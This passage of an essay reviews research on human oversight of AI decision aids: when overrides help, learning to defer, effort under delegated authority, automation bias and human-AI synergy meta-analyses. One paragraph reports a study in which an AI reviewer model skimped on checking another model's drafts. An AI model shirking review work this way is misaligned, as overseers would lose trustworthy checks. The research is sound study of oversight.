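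Suppose an officer is 95% confident on 100 occasions and right on 95 of them, so she is calibrated. If the AI disagrees with her only on the five occasions when she is wrong, her confidence doesn't help settle their disagreements. Detecting this requires a record of what both of them said in the same cases and what turned out to be true, because neither party's own record is enough.

The theorem concerns what a rule can guarantee, so a rule that fails in some situations may still work well in many others. The theorem also allows one exception, in which one party makes the decisions and the other corrects only obvious errors. This is safe because a calibrated person who is completely certain is always right. For example, an officer who knows that the suspicious freighter is her own navy's survey ship should cancel the patrol. She has *private information*, a relevant fact that the system lacks.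 However, the exception requires certainty that is never mistaken, and people often feel certain when they are wrong.

### Learning to defer

Where a joint record exists, a machine can learn from it which cases to pass to a person. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, called this *learning to defer*. In outline, it works as follows:

1. The designers collect past cases, with the facts available to the system, the expert's decision and the correct answer.
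2. For a new case, the system estimates how likely its own best answer is to be right.
3. It also estimates how likely the expert is to be right about a case like this one.
4. It answers if its own chance is higher, and otherwise passes the case to the expert.

Older methods left out the third step, so a system declined to answer whenever its confidence was low. Madras and colleagues give the example of a system that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. If doctors are even worse at detecting them, the system should answer despite its low confidence. The older approach and learning to defer are equivalent only if the expert's expected loss is the same in every case.

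*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) extended the method to any number of options. The system treats "defer" as another possible answer and learns when to choose it while learning the task. If the expert handles tankers well and fishing boats badly, a simple model can specialise in fishing boats and leave the tankers to her, instead of handling both moderately well.

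A system that learns when to defer can benefit from an expert's private information without having it, because the expert's record reflects what she knows. For example, it may learn that officers are usually right about ferries, perhaps because they know the captains. But it can't detect that an officer has just taken a phone call that changes her assessment of a particular ship. If the system decides that case itself, she may never see it, so learning to defer doesn't replace an override. Some hospitals have tested a similar division of work in breast screening, with AI handling the clearest scans.

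Later work has corrected and extended the method. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) addresses the choice between several experts and points out that some earlier training methods could miss a perfect division of the cases even when the model could represent one. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites extensions for missing expert decisions, limited workloads and conditions that change over time.

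These extensions still need data. Mozannar and Sontag assume that past and future cases come from the same distribution, and that someone has recorded both the expert's decisions and the right answers. These conditions might hold for a port that inspects thousands of containers a year, but they don't hold for a government that has faced four naval crises in thirty years, each with different ministers and a different opponent.

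### Authority and effort

The model so far holds h and f fixed, which assumes the officer always tries equally hard. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) examine how her effort depends on who has the final say.

In one model, an employer gives authority to either a person or an AI. The person chooses how hard to work, and working harder raises the chance of learning what each option is worth. The AI gets this information with a fixed probability and without effort. The one with authority chooses an option if it has enough information, and otherwise follows the other's recommendation. If neither has enough information, the one with authority chooses a safe neutral option. The person and the employer may want somewhat different things.

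A person with authority gets her preferred option whenever she works out the answer. Without authority, her work matters only when the AI has failed, so she puts in less effort. A better AI reduces her effort in both cases, a danger Athey and colleagues describe as falling "asleep at the wheel".

The table uses the simple effort costs from their paper. It assumes the employer gets 90% of the full value from the officer's favourite option, and the officer gets half of the full value from the employer's favourite.

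| AI's chance of finding the best option | Value to employer if officer has authority | Value to employer if AI has authority |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no AI) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 60% | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| 95% | 0.92 | 0.95 |

A mediocre AI is worse than none in this example, whoever decides, because it doesn't make up for the drop in the officer's effort. With these particular costs, an officer without AI always finds the answer, which exaggerates the harm. More generally, an employer may prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people working. Under some conditions, the employer may even prefer an AI biased against the person's interests, which Athey and colleagues call "antagonistic". Using such an AI to motivate someone who guards a cable seems dangerous, since she might follow its biased advice when she is tired.

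The model assumes that everyone knows how good the AI is. For strategic decisions they don't, and people may put in less effort because the AI's reputation is better than it deserves. If the officer in the table has authority and believes a 60% AI is a 95% AI, the value falls from 0.81 to about 0.76.

Paying people to stay alert becomes expensive as AI improves. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* calls this the "human-AI contracting paradox", a result by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. For example, suppose a checker is paid for each output that ends up correct, and she values the effort of checking one at $1. If 10% of outputs are wrong and checking always fixes them, checking raises her chance of being paid by ten percentage points, so it is worthwhile for her only if the payment is at least $10. If 1% are wrong, the payment must be at least $100, and the employer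 has to pay it for nearly every output.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes two limits besides pay: human inspectors miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, and even motivated supervisors can check only so much. So as p rises, the required ratio rises while h may fall. More accurate AI may also encourage an organisation to process more cases. In the paper's example, AI halves a review agency's error rate but triples the number of applications, so the number of harmful approvals rises by half.

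AI checkers may also try to save effort. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested one AI model that reviewed drafts written by another. In 96% of reviews, the reviewer looked up either everything or nothing, switching between the two at a stated error rate somewhere between 2% and 5%. The study covered one model on one task and provides little evidence about people, but it suggests that replacing a bored officer with a second AI may not solve the problem.

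### How much of the outcome is the person's doing

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure how much a person contributes to a system's actions. They use *entropy*, a measure of unpredictability. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome that is certain has none. They define a person's responsibility as the share of the final action's entropy that remains once the automation's outputs are known.

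An officer's responsibility is 0% if she always follows the AI, because her decisions can be predicted exactly from its recommendations, and 100% if her decisions are unrelated to them. Suppose the AI recommends sending a boat in half of all cases, and she reverses 5% of its recommendations to send one and 5% of its recommendations not to. Her responsibility is then about 29%. If she reversed 1% of each, it would be about 8%.

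Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a weapon that classifies targets under human control. They assumed an ideal operator who knows exactly how good the machine is and has information uncorrelated with the machine's. Even so, her responsibility fell below 20% when the machine was more than twice as sensitive as she was, and close to zero when it was three times as sensitive. Her responsibility was higher when she and the designers disagreed strongly about how bad different mistakes were, because she then had more reason to depart from the machine's advice. Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a person in the loop doesn't ensure that the person has much influence.

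The model ignores time, so it gives approval and veto the same score, although the two probably differ for an officer with ninety seconds to decide. The measure also counts influence regardless of quality, so an officer who tossed a coin for every decision would score 100%. Because it averages over all cases, it gives little weight to rare but very important interventions. Someone who reversed one recommendation in a thousand would score about 1%, even if she had rejected a false warning of a missile attack. A low score is therefore not a good reason to remove the person from strategic decisions.

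### When nobody knows how often the AI is right

Solving the override condition for p gives the AI accuracy at which overrides stop helping. For the officer with a ratio of 6.25 and equal losses, that accuracy is 86%. If good overrides avoid twenty times the loss that bad ones cause, it rises to 99.2%. A government that can't measure its AI's accuracy can still judge whether 99.2% is plausible for decisions about blockades.

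Even if the software gave the right recommendation in all of the last twenty crises, its error rate could be as high as 14% by the usual 95% confidence standard, and that limit applies only if the next crisis resembles those twenty. The officer's h and f are just as uncertain, since exercises may not show how she behaves when the danger is real.

The losses may be easier to judge, at least roughly. Suppose the navy thinks that wrongly closing the strait, which might start a war, is twenty times as bad as wrongly leaving it open, and that the AI's accuracy is somewhere between 60% and 95%. If the AI recommends closing the strait, an officer's veto helps as long as her ratio exceeds a threshold between 0.08 and 0.95, depending on the AI's accuracy. Anyone who does better than chance clears that threshold. If the AI recommends waiting and she wants to close the strait, the threshold is between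 30 and 380. On those assumptions, the navy should make it easy to veto a closure and much harder to order one against the AI's advice. If it thought that wrongly leaving the strait open was the worse mistake, it should do the opposite by the same arithmetic.

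## Experiments on how much of the decision to automate

The share of a system's errors that an officer catches depends partly on what the software does before she gets involved. Experimenters have studied this by giving people the same task with different amounts of automation and then making the automation fail. Many expected more automation to help while it works and do more harm when it fails, a trade-off called the *lumberjack effect* after the saying "the higher the tree, the harder it falls."

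### Pooling 18 experiments

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) describe how they tested this idea in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. Within each experiment, they ranked a design higher if it automated a stage more completely, automated a later stage or automated more stages. They ranked working by hand lowest.

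They then ranked the results, treating two designs as tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant. For each experiment they calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is +1 if they agree completely and −1 if one reverses the other. These are the averages:

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.509 |
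| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.337 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 |
| Perceived workload | 12 | −0.242 |

*Situation awareness* means knowing what the system and its surroundings are doing. Some experiments measured it by asking participants questions, and others inferred its loss from mistakes such as following wrong advice.

The correlations give the direction of each effect but not its size, because ranks don't show whether a person took two seconds longer to respond or two minutes. The result for failures is also less uniform than its average suggests, since only five of the nine experiments found worse performance with more automation.

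The harm seemed greatest when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. Six experiments had compared designs on both sides of that line, but only two had measured performance after the automation failed. In those two, the correlation with performance after a failure averaged −0.90. This supports the common design advice to let the machine interpret the situation and leave at least part of the choice of action to a person, though both results came from the same three researchers in Berlin.

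### A simulated life-support system

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes one of those two experiments. In it, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When a valve leaked or a sensor failed, an alarm went off, and the student had to find the cause, order the right repair and control the affected subsystem by hand for the minute the repair took. Meanwhile, the student had other jobs, such as recording the carbon dioxide level every minute.

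One group of students worked without help. A second group got a diagnosis from the software with each alarm. A third group also got a list of actions to take, and a fourth had the software carry out those actions once the student approved. Students could check a diagnosis by opening two to four readings, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds.

All three aids improved performance and reduced workload. Students had trouble taking over after a breakdown only if the software had been carrying out the actions itself, not if it had given them a list of recommended actions. The harm therefore appeared one stage later in this experiment than in the meta-analysis.

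A breakdown is also unusually obvious, whereas an officer deciding whether to override usually faces a recommendation that looks normal and may be wrong. In the Berlin experiment, students showed automation bias with all three aids, and the degree of automation did not affect it. In earlier experiments with the same kind of task, between 21% and 75% of participants had followed a wrong diagnosis, mostly without checking it properly. A follow-up experiment by Manzey and colleagues found that some people opened the right readings and still went wrong, because they either dismissed what they saw or did not take it in. Requiring officers to open the evidence before approving would not prevent those errors.

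Other experiments did find that wrong recommendations are more harmful than wrong analysis. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had 18 people perform a command-and-control task in which they matched friendly units to enemy targets. The software either just organised the relevant information or also supported the decision at one of three levels, the highest of which recommended a single pairing. Every kind of support helped when it was correct, but wrong support made decisions less accurate than working by hand, especially when the software recommended a specific choice. When the software was less reliable overall, the difference between information and recommendations largely disappeared, perhaps because people had learned to doubt both.

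Sarter and Schroeder (2001) found a similar pattern among airline pilots handling ice on the wings or tail. Some pilots had a display that identified where the ice was, and others had one that also recommended a response. Pilots did worse with wrong information from either display than with no display, and they did worst when the display also recommended a response. They followed the wrong recommendation even though they could feel the aircraft behaving in a way that contradicted it.

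There is also a little evidence about vetoes. Lorenz and colleagues (2002) compared an aid that recommended repairs with one that performed them unless the operator objected within a fixed time. People with the veto spent more time checking the diagnosis and did better when the automation later broke down. Manzey and colleagues point out that the two groups were under different time pressure and improved a lot with practice, so the veto may not have been the cause. Still, the result counts against assuming that people always pay less attention when a machine does more.

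### The nuclear control-room dispute

Students took part in 14 of the 18 pooled experiments. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), by Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, reports on licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control-room simulator. Eight crews tested the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with software that automated the procedure to one of three degrees. During the test, a relief valve stuck open, and the crew had to isolate it by closing another valve. The same fault caused problems twice more, during another disturbance and after an automatic reactor shutdown.

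Crews with more automation handled the fault no worse than crews with less, and they did not report a lower workload. Their situation awareness improved, contrary to the lumberjack effect, under which more automation reduces it. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the effect is of little use to designers of complex systems.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, for five reasons:

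- The valve failed, but the procedure software did not. A system that helps people to manage faults, and keeps working, might well improve how they manage one.
- Situation awareness was measured by asking operators afterwards how important various plant readings had been. Someone can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
- Operators themselves reported more difficulty staying involved as automation increased, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight.
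- Eight crews may be too few to reveal a real difference.
- The experiment had no measure of routine performance, so it couldn't show a trade-off between routine work and failures.

Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They added data from two more scenarios in the same series, which raised the calculated statistical power to 94%, and again found no effect on response time or task performance. They also objected that the meta-analysis had itself accepted indirect measures of situation awareness. They thought operators' opinions could reflect unfamiliarity with the new procedures.

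The extra data largely answer the complaint about sample size, but the objection about the valve is harder to answer. The software could not continue because of a fault in the plant, and nothing it told the crew was wrong. The experiment therefore shows that automating a procedure need not make trained crews worse at handling plant faults, but it provides little evidence about whether they would notice a wrong instruction from the software.

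Jamieson and Skraaning have better support for their warning against generalising from students. Their 2018 presentation, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, compared six experiments in realistic settings, two of them their own. None showed that more automation led to worse performance after a breakdown. But they counted only routine performance from Sarter and Schroeder's experiment, in which professional pilots in a full simulator did worse when given a wrong recommendation instead of wrong information.

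Part of the original claim still holds. More automation usually improves routine work, though four of the 16 experiments found no such gain. Novices, at least, are often slower or worse at taking back a task after letting a machine carry it out. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students managed simulated air traffic. For half of them, the software highlighted aircraft that might collide. For the other half, it moved the aircraft apart itself. The software failed on six of 30 conflicts. Students whose software normally resolved conflicts took 12.1 seconds longer to step in than the other students, although they caught about as many.

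Only a few experiments support the claim that matters most for overrides, which is that a wrong recommendation does more harm than a wrong analysis. The claim is plausible, since a recommendation gives people a reason to stop looking. But there is too little evidence to support a firm rule that machines should do the analysis and leave the choice to people.

### Alarms and silence

Software that only flags problems can still mislead people, by raising a false alarm or by staying silent when something is wrong. The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished *compliance*, which is responding to an alarm, from *reliance*, which is carrying on as normal when there is none. The duty officer at the warning centre complies when she investigates an amber track and relies when she ignores the grey ones.

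Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether false alarms reduce only compliance and missed events reduce only reliance. In their experiment, 32 students kept a moving target in their sights while an imperfect alarm helped them monitor a second display. Misses reduced only reliance, but false alarms reduced both and hurt overall performance more. False alarms are hard to overlook, which may be why they also made students trust the system less when it was silent.

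Professionals don't necessarily react in the same way. *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007) found a marginal trend in the opposite direction, with controllers doing worse when the automation tended to miss conflicts. Wickens and other colleagues (2009) later examined 495 real conflict alerts from American air traffic control centres, of which 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored more alerts, but there was no sign that they ignored more of the true ones or reacted to them later. They had often begun to move the aircraft before the alert sounded. Controllers can tell which alerts to ignore because they can see the traffic, unlike an officer who sees only the alerts.

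These results complicate the choice of a threshold, because the usual calculation assumes that officers respond to alerts in the same way no matter how many are false. If a lower threshold leads them to dismiss alerts, some of the extra detections are wasted. But lower reliance can be useful if an officer who no longer trusts the absence of an alert checks a few grey tracks herself.

A failure can be more dangerous in software that flags problems than in software that acts on them. In another air-traffic experiment at the University of Western Australia, 192 participants had software that highlighted possible conflicts, software that resolved them, or both. The automation failed only once. When participants had only highlighting and it failed, the share who missed the conflict was 42 percentage points higher than when software that resolved conflicts failed, apparently because they had relied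 on the highlighting to know where to look. When participants had both and only the resolving software failed, they noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than people who had that software alone, because the conflict was still highlighted.

This looks inconsistent with the results of Griffiths and colleagues, whose students stepped in sooner with highlighting. They may have done so because they saw six failures and learned to check aircraft that weren't highlighted. A single failure better matches the situation of an officer whose software has worked for months. For her, a system that only flags threats may be a weaker safeguard than it appears, unless she regularly looks at something the system didn't flag.

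### When the recommendation appears

Designers can also vary when people see the machine's answer without changing what the machine does. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants used a supposed AI to help them judge whether defendants were guilty. Wrong support made their judgments less accurate, particularly if they saw it before judging for themselves.

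Asking people for their own judgment before showing them the AI's can make them reject good advice as well as bad. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's answer were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. They took no longer to complete the task.

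In the override condition, the radiologists overturned more of the AI's errors but also more of its correct answers, so committing first doesn't always help. Labels that state the AI's confidence can have a similar effect. In one experiment, participants rejected more wrong advice when the automation was labeled only "somewhat" confident, but they also accepted less of its correct advice, and the labels brought no overall benefit. A more transparent display in the same experiment improved participants' decisions about when to use the advice.

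A *cognitive forcing function* is a feature that interrupts quick acceptance so that people think for themselves. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 participants, who chose healthier substitutes for ingredients in meals. One design asked for an answer before showing the AI's, another made people wait for the recommendation, and a third showed it only if they asked. Together, these designs reduced acceptance of wrong recommendations compared with showing a recommendation and explanation straight away. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. Staff who could choose their own interface would probably avoid these designs.

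Withholding the recommendation altogether is the most thorough way to make people form their own view. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) reports three experiments on similar food choices. People made better decisions when they saw a recommendation and an explanation, either before or after choosing for themselves, but they learned nothing about nutrition. When they saw only the explanation and had to work out the answer, they made better decisions and also learned about nutrition. A duty officer who saw the relevant facts about a ship but no proposed response might likewise get practice that she would need if the software failed.

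Most of these experiments used simulated AI or narrow models. Macnamara (2026) argues that early research on automation bias used rudimentary systems that followed fixed rules, and that people may be especially prone to over-trust AI that imitates expert judgment. *GenAI as Complete Cognitive Automation for Untrained Users at Population Scale* (2026) asks whether the lumberjack effect holds for generative AI, which can automate all four stages at once. That question is open, but the commentary is wrong to say that the effect was established only with trained operators, since most of the participants were students.

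In the randomised trial reported in *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 clinicians written diagnostic cases and a large language model (a customised GPT). The model gave its opinion either before or after the clinician did, then wrote a comparison of the two. Clinicians scored 85% when the model went first and 82% when they went first, a difference that was not statistically significant. Clinicians using conventional resources scored 75%, and the model alone scored 90%.

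Because the AI was so accurate, clinicians had few errors to catch, so the trial could show little about whether committing to an answer first protects people from bad advice. It does suggest that asking them to commit first need not reduce accuracy much. Committing first also creates a record of what people thought before they saw the AI's answer. Without that record, an organisation can see that an officer accepted a wrong recommendation, but it can't tell whether the recommendation led her to abandon the right answer or she would have made the same mistake alone.

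## Experiments comparing people, AI and the two together

The clinicians in that trial did better with the model than without it, but the model did better still by itself. The same pattern holds on average across experiments that make both comparisons. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI. On average, people with AI did moderately better than people alone (g = 0.53), which is called augmentation. In the 171 results from experiments that also tested the AI by itself, the combination did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35), so there was no overall synergy.

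*g* is the difference between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary (their standard deviation), with a correction for small samples. Suppose officers at the warning centre working alone average 70 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10. A *g* of 0.53 would mean that officers with AI average 75.3, which is better than about 70% of the officers working alone. A *g* of −0.35 would mean that officers with AI average 3.5 points less than either the officers alone or the AI alone, whichever scored higher. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers pool tests of speed, accuracy and creative quality, although the same *g* may differ greatly in practical importance from one measure to another.

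Only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone. The other 397 can show whether AI helped people, but not whether the people improved on the AI's performance. The two groups of experiments may also differ in other ways, so their averages can't simply be combined.

### Variation between experiments

Results varied greatly between experiments. In both comparisons, about 93% of the variation reflected real differences between results rather than chance in who took part. A rough calculation from the published margin of error suggests that the true effects, which average −0.35, have a standard deviation of about 0.6. If they follow a bell curve, people and AI would achieve synergy in roughly a quarter of experiments. The average therefore poorly predicts the result at any particular warning centre.

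*AutoAnalysis* is also unusual because AI agents search for new papers, decide which qualify, extract the numbers and update the averages on a schedule. A second agent, from a different developer's model family, rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the first screening decisions and found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size among the extracted results. Vaccaro and colleagues also checked 30 papers per stage themselves, which they call a sanity check. Smaller experiments reported larger benefits from AI, which can be a sign that small experiments with disappointing results go unpublished. Leaving out the outliers shrinks the shortfall from −0.35 to −0.20.

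People gained more from AI when it was better at the task than they were, when it explained its output, and when the two handled different parts of the task. Dividing the task was also associated with better results compared with whichever of the two did better alone. Crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for small payments, gained less than other participants. Because these factors overlap and the analysis tested many of them one at a time, they are better treated as ideas to test in new experiments than as design rules.

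### Who is stronger alone

The same three researchers had done this work by hand two years earlier. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of them on older kinds of AI. The two analyses share almost no studies.

| | 2024 review | *AutoAnalysis*, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
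| Results pooled | 370 | 1,955 (171 with AI alone) |
| Person with AI against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The 2024 review found that people and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

In over 95% of the systems in that review, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which may explain much of the split. A person who is better than the AI can match her own unaided score by ignoring it, and she improves on that score whenever she uses its advice well. If the AI is better, she can match its score only by always deferring to it or by spotting its errors unusually well. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

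*AutoAnalysis* gives less support to the finding that combining people and AI helps when the person is the stronger of the two. With generative AI, people gained a lot over working alone when the AI was stronger, but not when they were stronger themselves. When the person is stronger, beating the person alone is the same as synergy, so the gain of 0.46 may not carry over to newer systems.

The 2024 review also compared decision tasks with creative tasks. When choosing from a fixed set of options, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). When producing something open-ended, such as a text or an image, they did somewhat better (g = 0.19). The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain on creative tasks, based on only 34 results, was not. One possible reason for the difference is that creative work is easier to divide,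 with a person supplying the idea and the AI filling in routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each worked out a complete answer, and one of the answers then had to be dropped.

### How a final say can lower accuracy

In one example from the 2024 review, *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), crowdworkers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone who had never stayed at the hotel. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%.

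In 100 reviews, the AI alone would get 73 right, and the AI with people intervening would get 69. People might, for example, have corrected 9 of the AI's 27 errors but overturned 13 of its 73 right answers. That would be a respectable record of catching errors, but it would fail the override condition.

People who are right 55% of the time on a two-way choice do only slightly better than chance. If their errors were independent of the AI's, they would be right in only 31% of their disagreements with it. They get no sign of this at the time, because each disagreement looks to them like a case where they have noticed something the AI missed.

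The same experiment included a task at which people were better than the AI, identifying birds from ten species. The interface was the same, and the AI was again 73% accurate. Participants scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Again assuming independent errors, the person would be right in 61% of the cases where exactly one of the two was right.

The AI in both tasks was a mock-up. For each participant, Cabrera and colleagues set its answers so that it was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases but only 3 of 10 cases from two other groups. In the hotel task, those groups were very short reviews and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. Some participants saw a warning whenever a case from either group came up, for instance that the AI was only 20% accurate on reviews of that type. The 69% and 90% appear to come from the participants who saw these warnings, because they match the reported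 gains for that group. Seeing the AI's answers without warnings did not significantly improve overall accuracy in either task.

With only two possible answers, an AI that is right 20% of the time is very informative, because the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. A participant who accepted every answer that had no warning and reversed every answer that had one would have scored 87%. But the warnings had no significant effect on accuracy for the hotel reviews that carried them. Participants did better mainly because they followed the AI more on the other reviews. In the bird task, participants who were warned that the AI confused two kinds of woodpecker knew what to look for and corrected more of its mistakes. Warnings seem to help most when people can work out the right answer once they doubt the AI's.

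The groups were small, with about 25 people each, and participants believed the AI was 90% accurate. But later work with a language model also suggests that people add most when they know something the AI doesn't. An experiment published in 2022 found that people who talked with a language model answered hard questions better than people or the model did alone. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Their explanation is that participants gave their own answer when they already knew it and otherwise accepted the model's, which takes no skill at spotting its errors.

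Recchia and colleagues then had 192 people answer questions chosen to be outside their knowledge, with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. In a second study, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. As models learn more, people's own knowledge will give them an advantage on fewer questions.

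### Rejecting a good algorithm

In the original experiments on algorithm aversion, most participants who had no information about the algorithm's performance chose to rely on it. Algorithm aversion may therefore not explain why the hotel reviewers overruled an AI that was better than they were.

In a follow-up study, Dietvorst and colleagues asked 288 people in a university laboratory to predict how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a maths test. Participants could use a statistical model and knew its predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Among those who had to take the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. This rose to 76% among those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could change any 10 of the 20 forecasts freely. Participants who could make changes also predicted more accurately and earned more,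 because more of them used the model.

A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how far participants could adjust each forecast.

| Largest change allowed | Share who chose the model | Average change made |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

Letting people modify a model's forecasts very slightly raised their use of the model almost as much as letting them make larger changes. This finding is useful if the model is good and the problem is getting people to use it. But a change of two percentiles can do almost nothing to correct an error of 17.5 percentiles, so an override large enough to get people to accept the model may be far too small to protect them from its mistakes. A navy could give its officers a similarly small adjustment and see acceptance rise without learning whether they could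 stop a bad recommendation.

Other experiments found less resistance to algorithmic advice. Logg and colleagues (2019) reported *algorithm appreciation*, in which people gave more weight to the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The effect weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, as an officer with an override does. Experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

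### Less effort with better AI

Aversion would lead people to use AI too little. Economic models of effort predict the opposite danger, that people will stop trying once the AI is good. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a field experiment in which he hired 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 job applications each. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's skills, and he told the recruiters to judge only mathematical ability, so he knew the right answer for every candidate. Recruiters received no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85%, or perfect predictions. They knew roughly how accurate their AI was and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

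| AI | Advice followed | Final accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Perfect | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the 85% AI, the better of the two imperfect ones, followed its advice more than those with the weaker AI and spent about a third less time on each application, but were no more accurate. The time difference fits the idea that good AI reduces effort, but recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long as those with no AI. Recruiters with the weaker AI took ten seconds longer, perhaps because they were checking advice they distrusted. The two groups with AI did not differ significantly in how many sections of the applications they opened.

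The evidence that worse AI made recruiters more accurate is weak. When decisions were simply counted as right or wrong, the two groups differed by one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.5). The difference came close to statistical significance only on a ten-point scale that also rewarded recruiters for being confident when right (p = 0.05 to 0.06). The economist Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the result would replicate. He notes that the two descriptions of the AI differed in several phrases as well as in the accuracy figure. For instance, one AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the other had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". Any of these differences might have changed how hard the recruiters worked.

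Based on the same numbers, Collins would instead remove the recruiters from a simple prediction task like this, because they were right 74% of the time using an AI that was right 85% of the time. Even recruiters who were given perfect predictions, and had read that the AI was right in over 99% of cases, rejected about 15% of its advice. Perfect predictions also raised accuracy less for experienced recruiters (11 points) than for inexperienced ones (17 points), which resembles the pattern among experienced forecasters.

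In this experiment, too little trust in the AI reduced accuracy more than too little effort did. But the recruiters had almost nothing to contribute, because they saw the same sort of information as the AI and had instructions to consider only mathematics. Dell'Acqua supports his argument with a model in which a person who makes the effort always finds the right answer, whereas his unaided recruiters found it 72% of the time. Keeping people alert is more useful when paying attention lets them find facts that the AI lacks.

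### Single sessions without feedback

Most of these participants had not used the AI before, used it for less than an hour and never learned which of their decisions were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that this makes people look worse than they would be with practice. They reviewed all 74 papers in the 2024 review and found that the typical study had one session of 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 papers gave outcome feedback in any condition.

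People and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone when there was feedback (g = 0.12) and slightly worse when there wasn't (g = −0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger in studies where the AI explained its output (g = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). Explanations may help people learn when to trust an AI only if they also find out when it was wrong, and may otherwise just make its answers more persuasive.

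Berger and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is tentative. The figure for explanations with feedback is based on 24 results. None of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so those that provided it may have differed in other ways. There are some signs that people learn during an experiment, though. Accuracy among the hotel reviewers who saw warnings rose by about 0.6 percentage points with each review, or about 18 points over the session. But feedback doesn't always bring people up to the AI's level. Dell'Acqua's recruiters were told the right answer for each of their first 12 applications, eight of which came with AI advice, yet their later accuracy was still well below the AI's 85%.

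Longer use could also make people worse, through boredom or fading skills. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they use it. They separate four effects, which the warning centre can illustrate:

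- The *immediate effect* is how much better an officer decides on the day she first gets the software than if she had never had it.
- The *habituation effect* is the difference between an officer who has used it for a year and one who is using it for the first time.
- The *global effect* compares an officer who has always had it with one who never has. It equals the sum of the first two.
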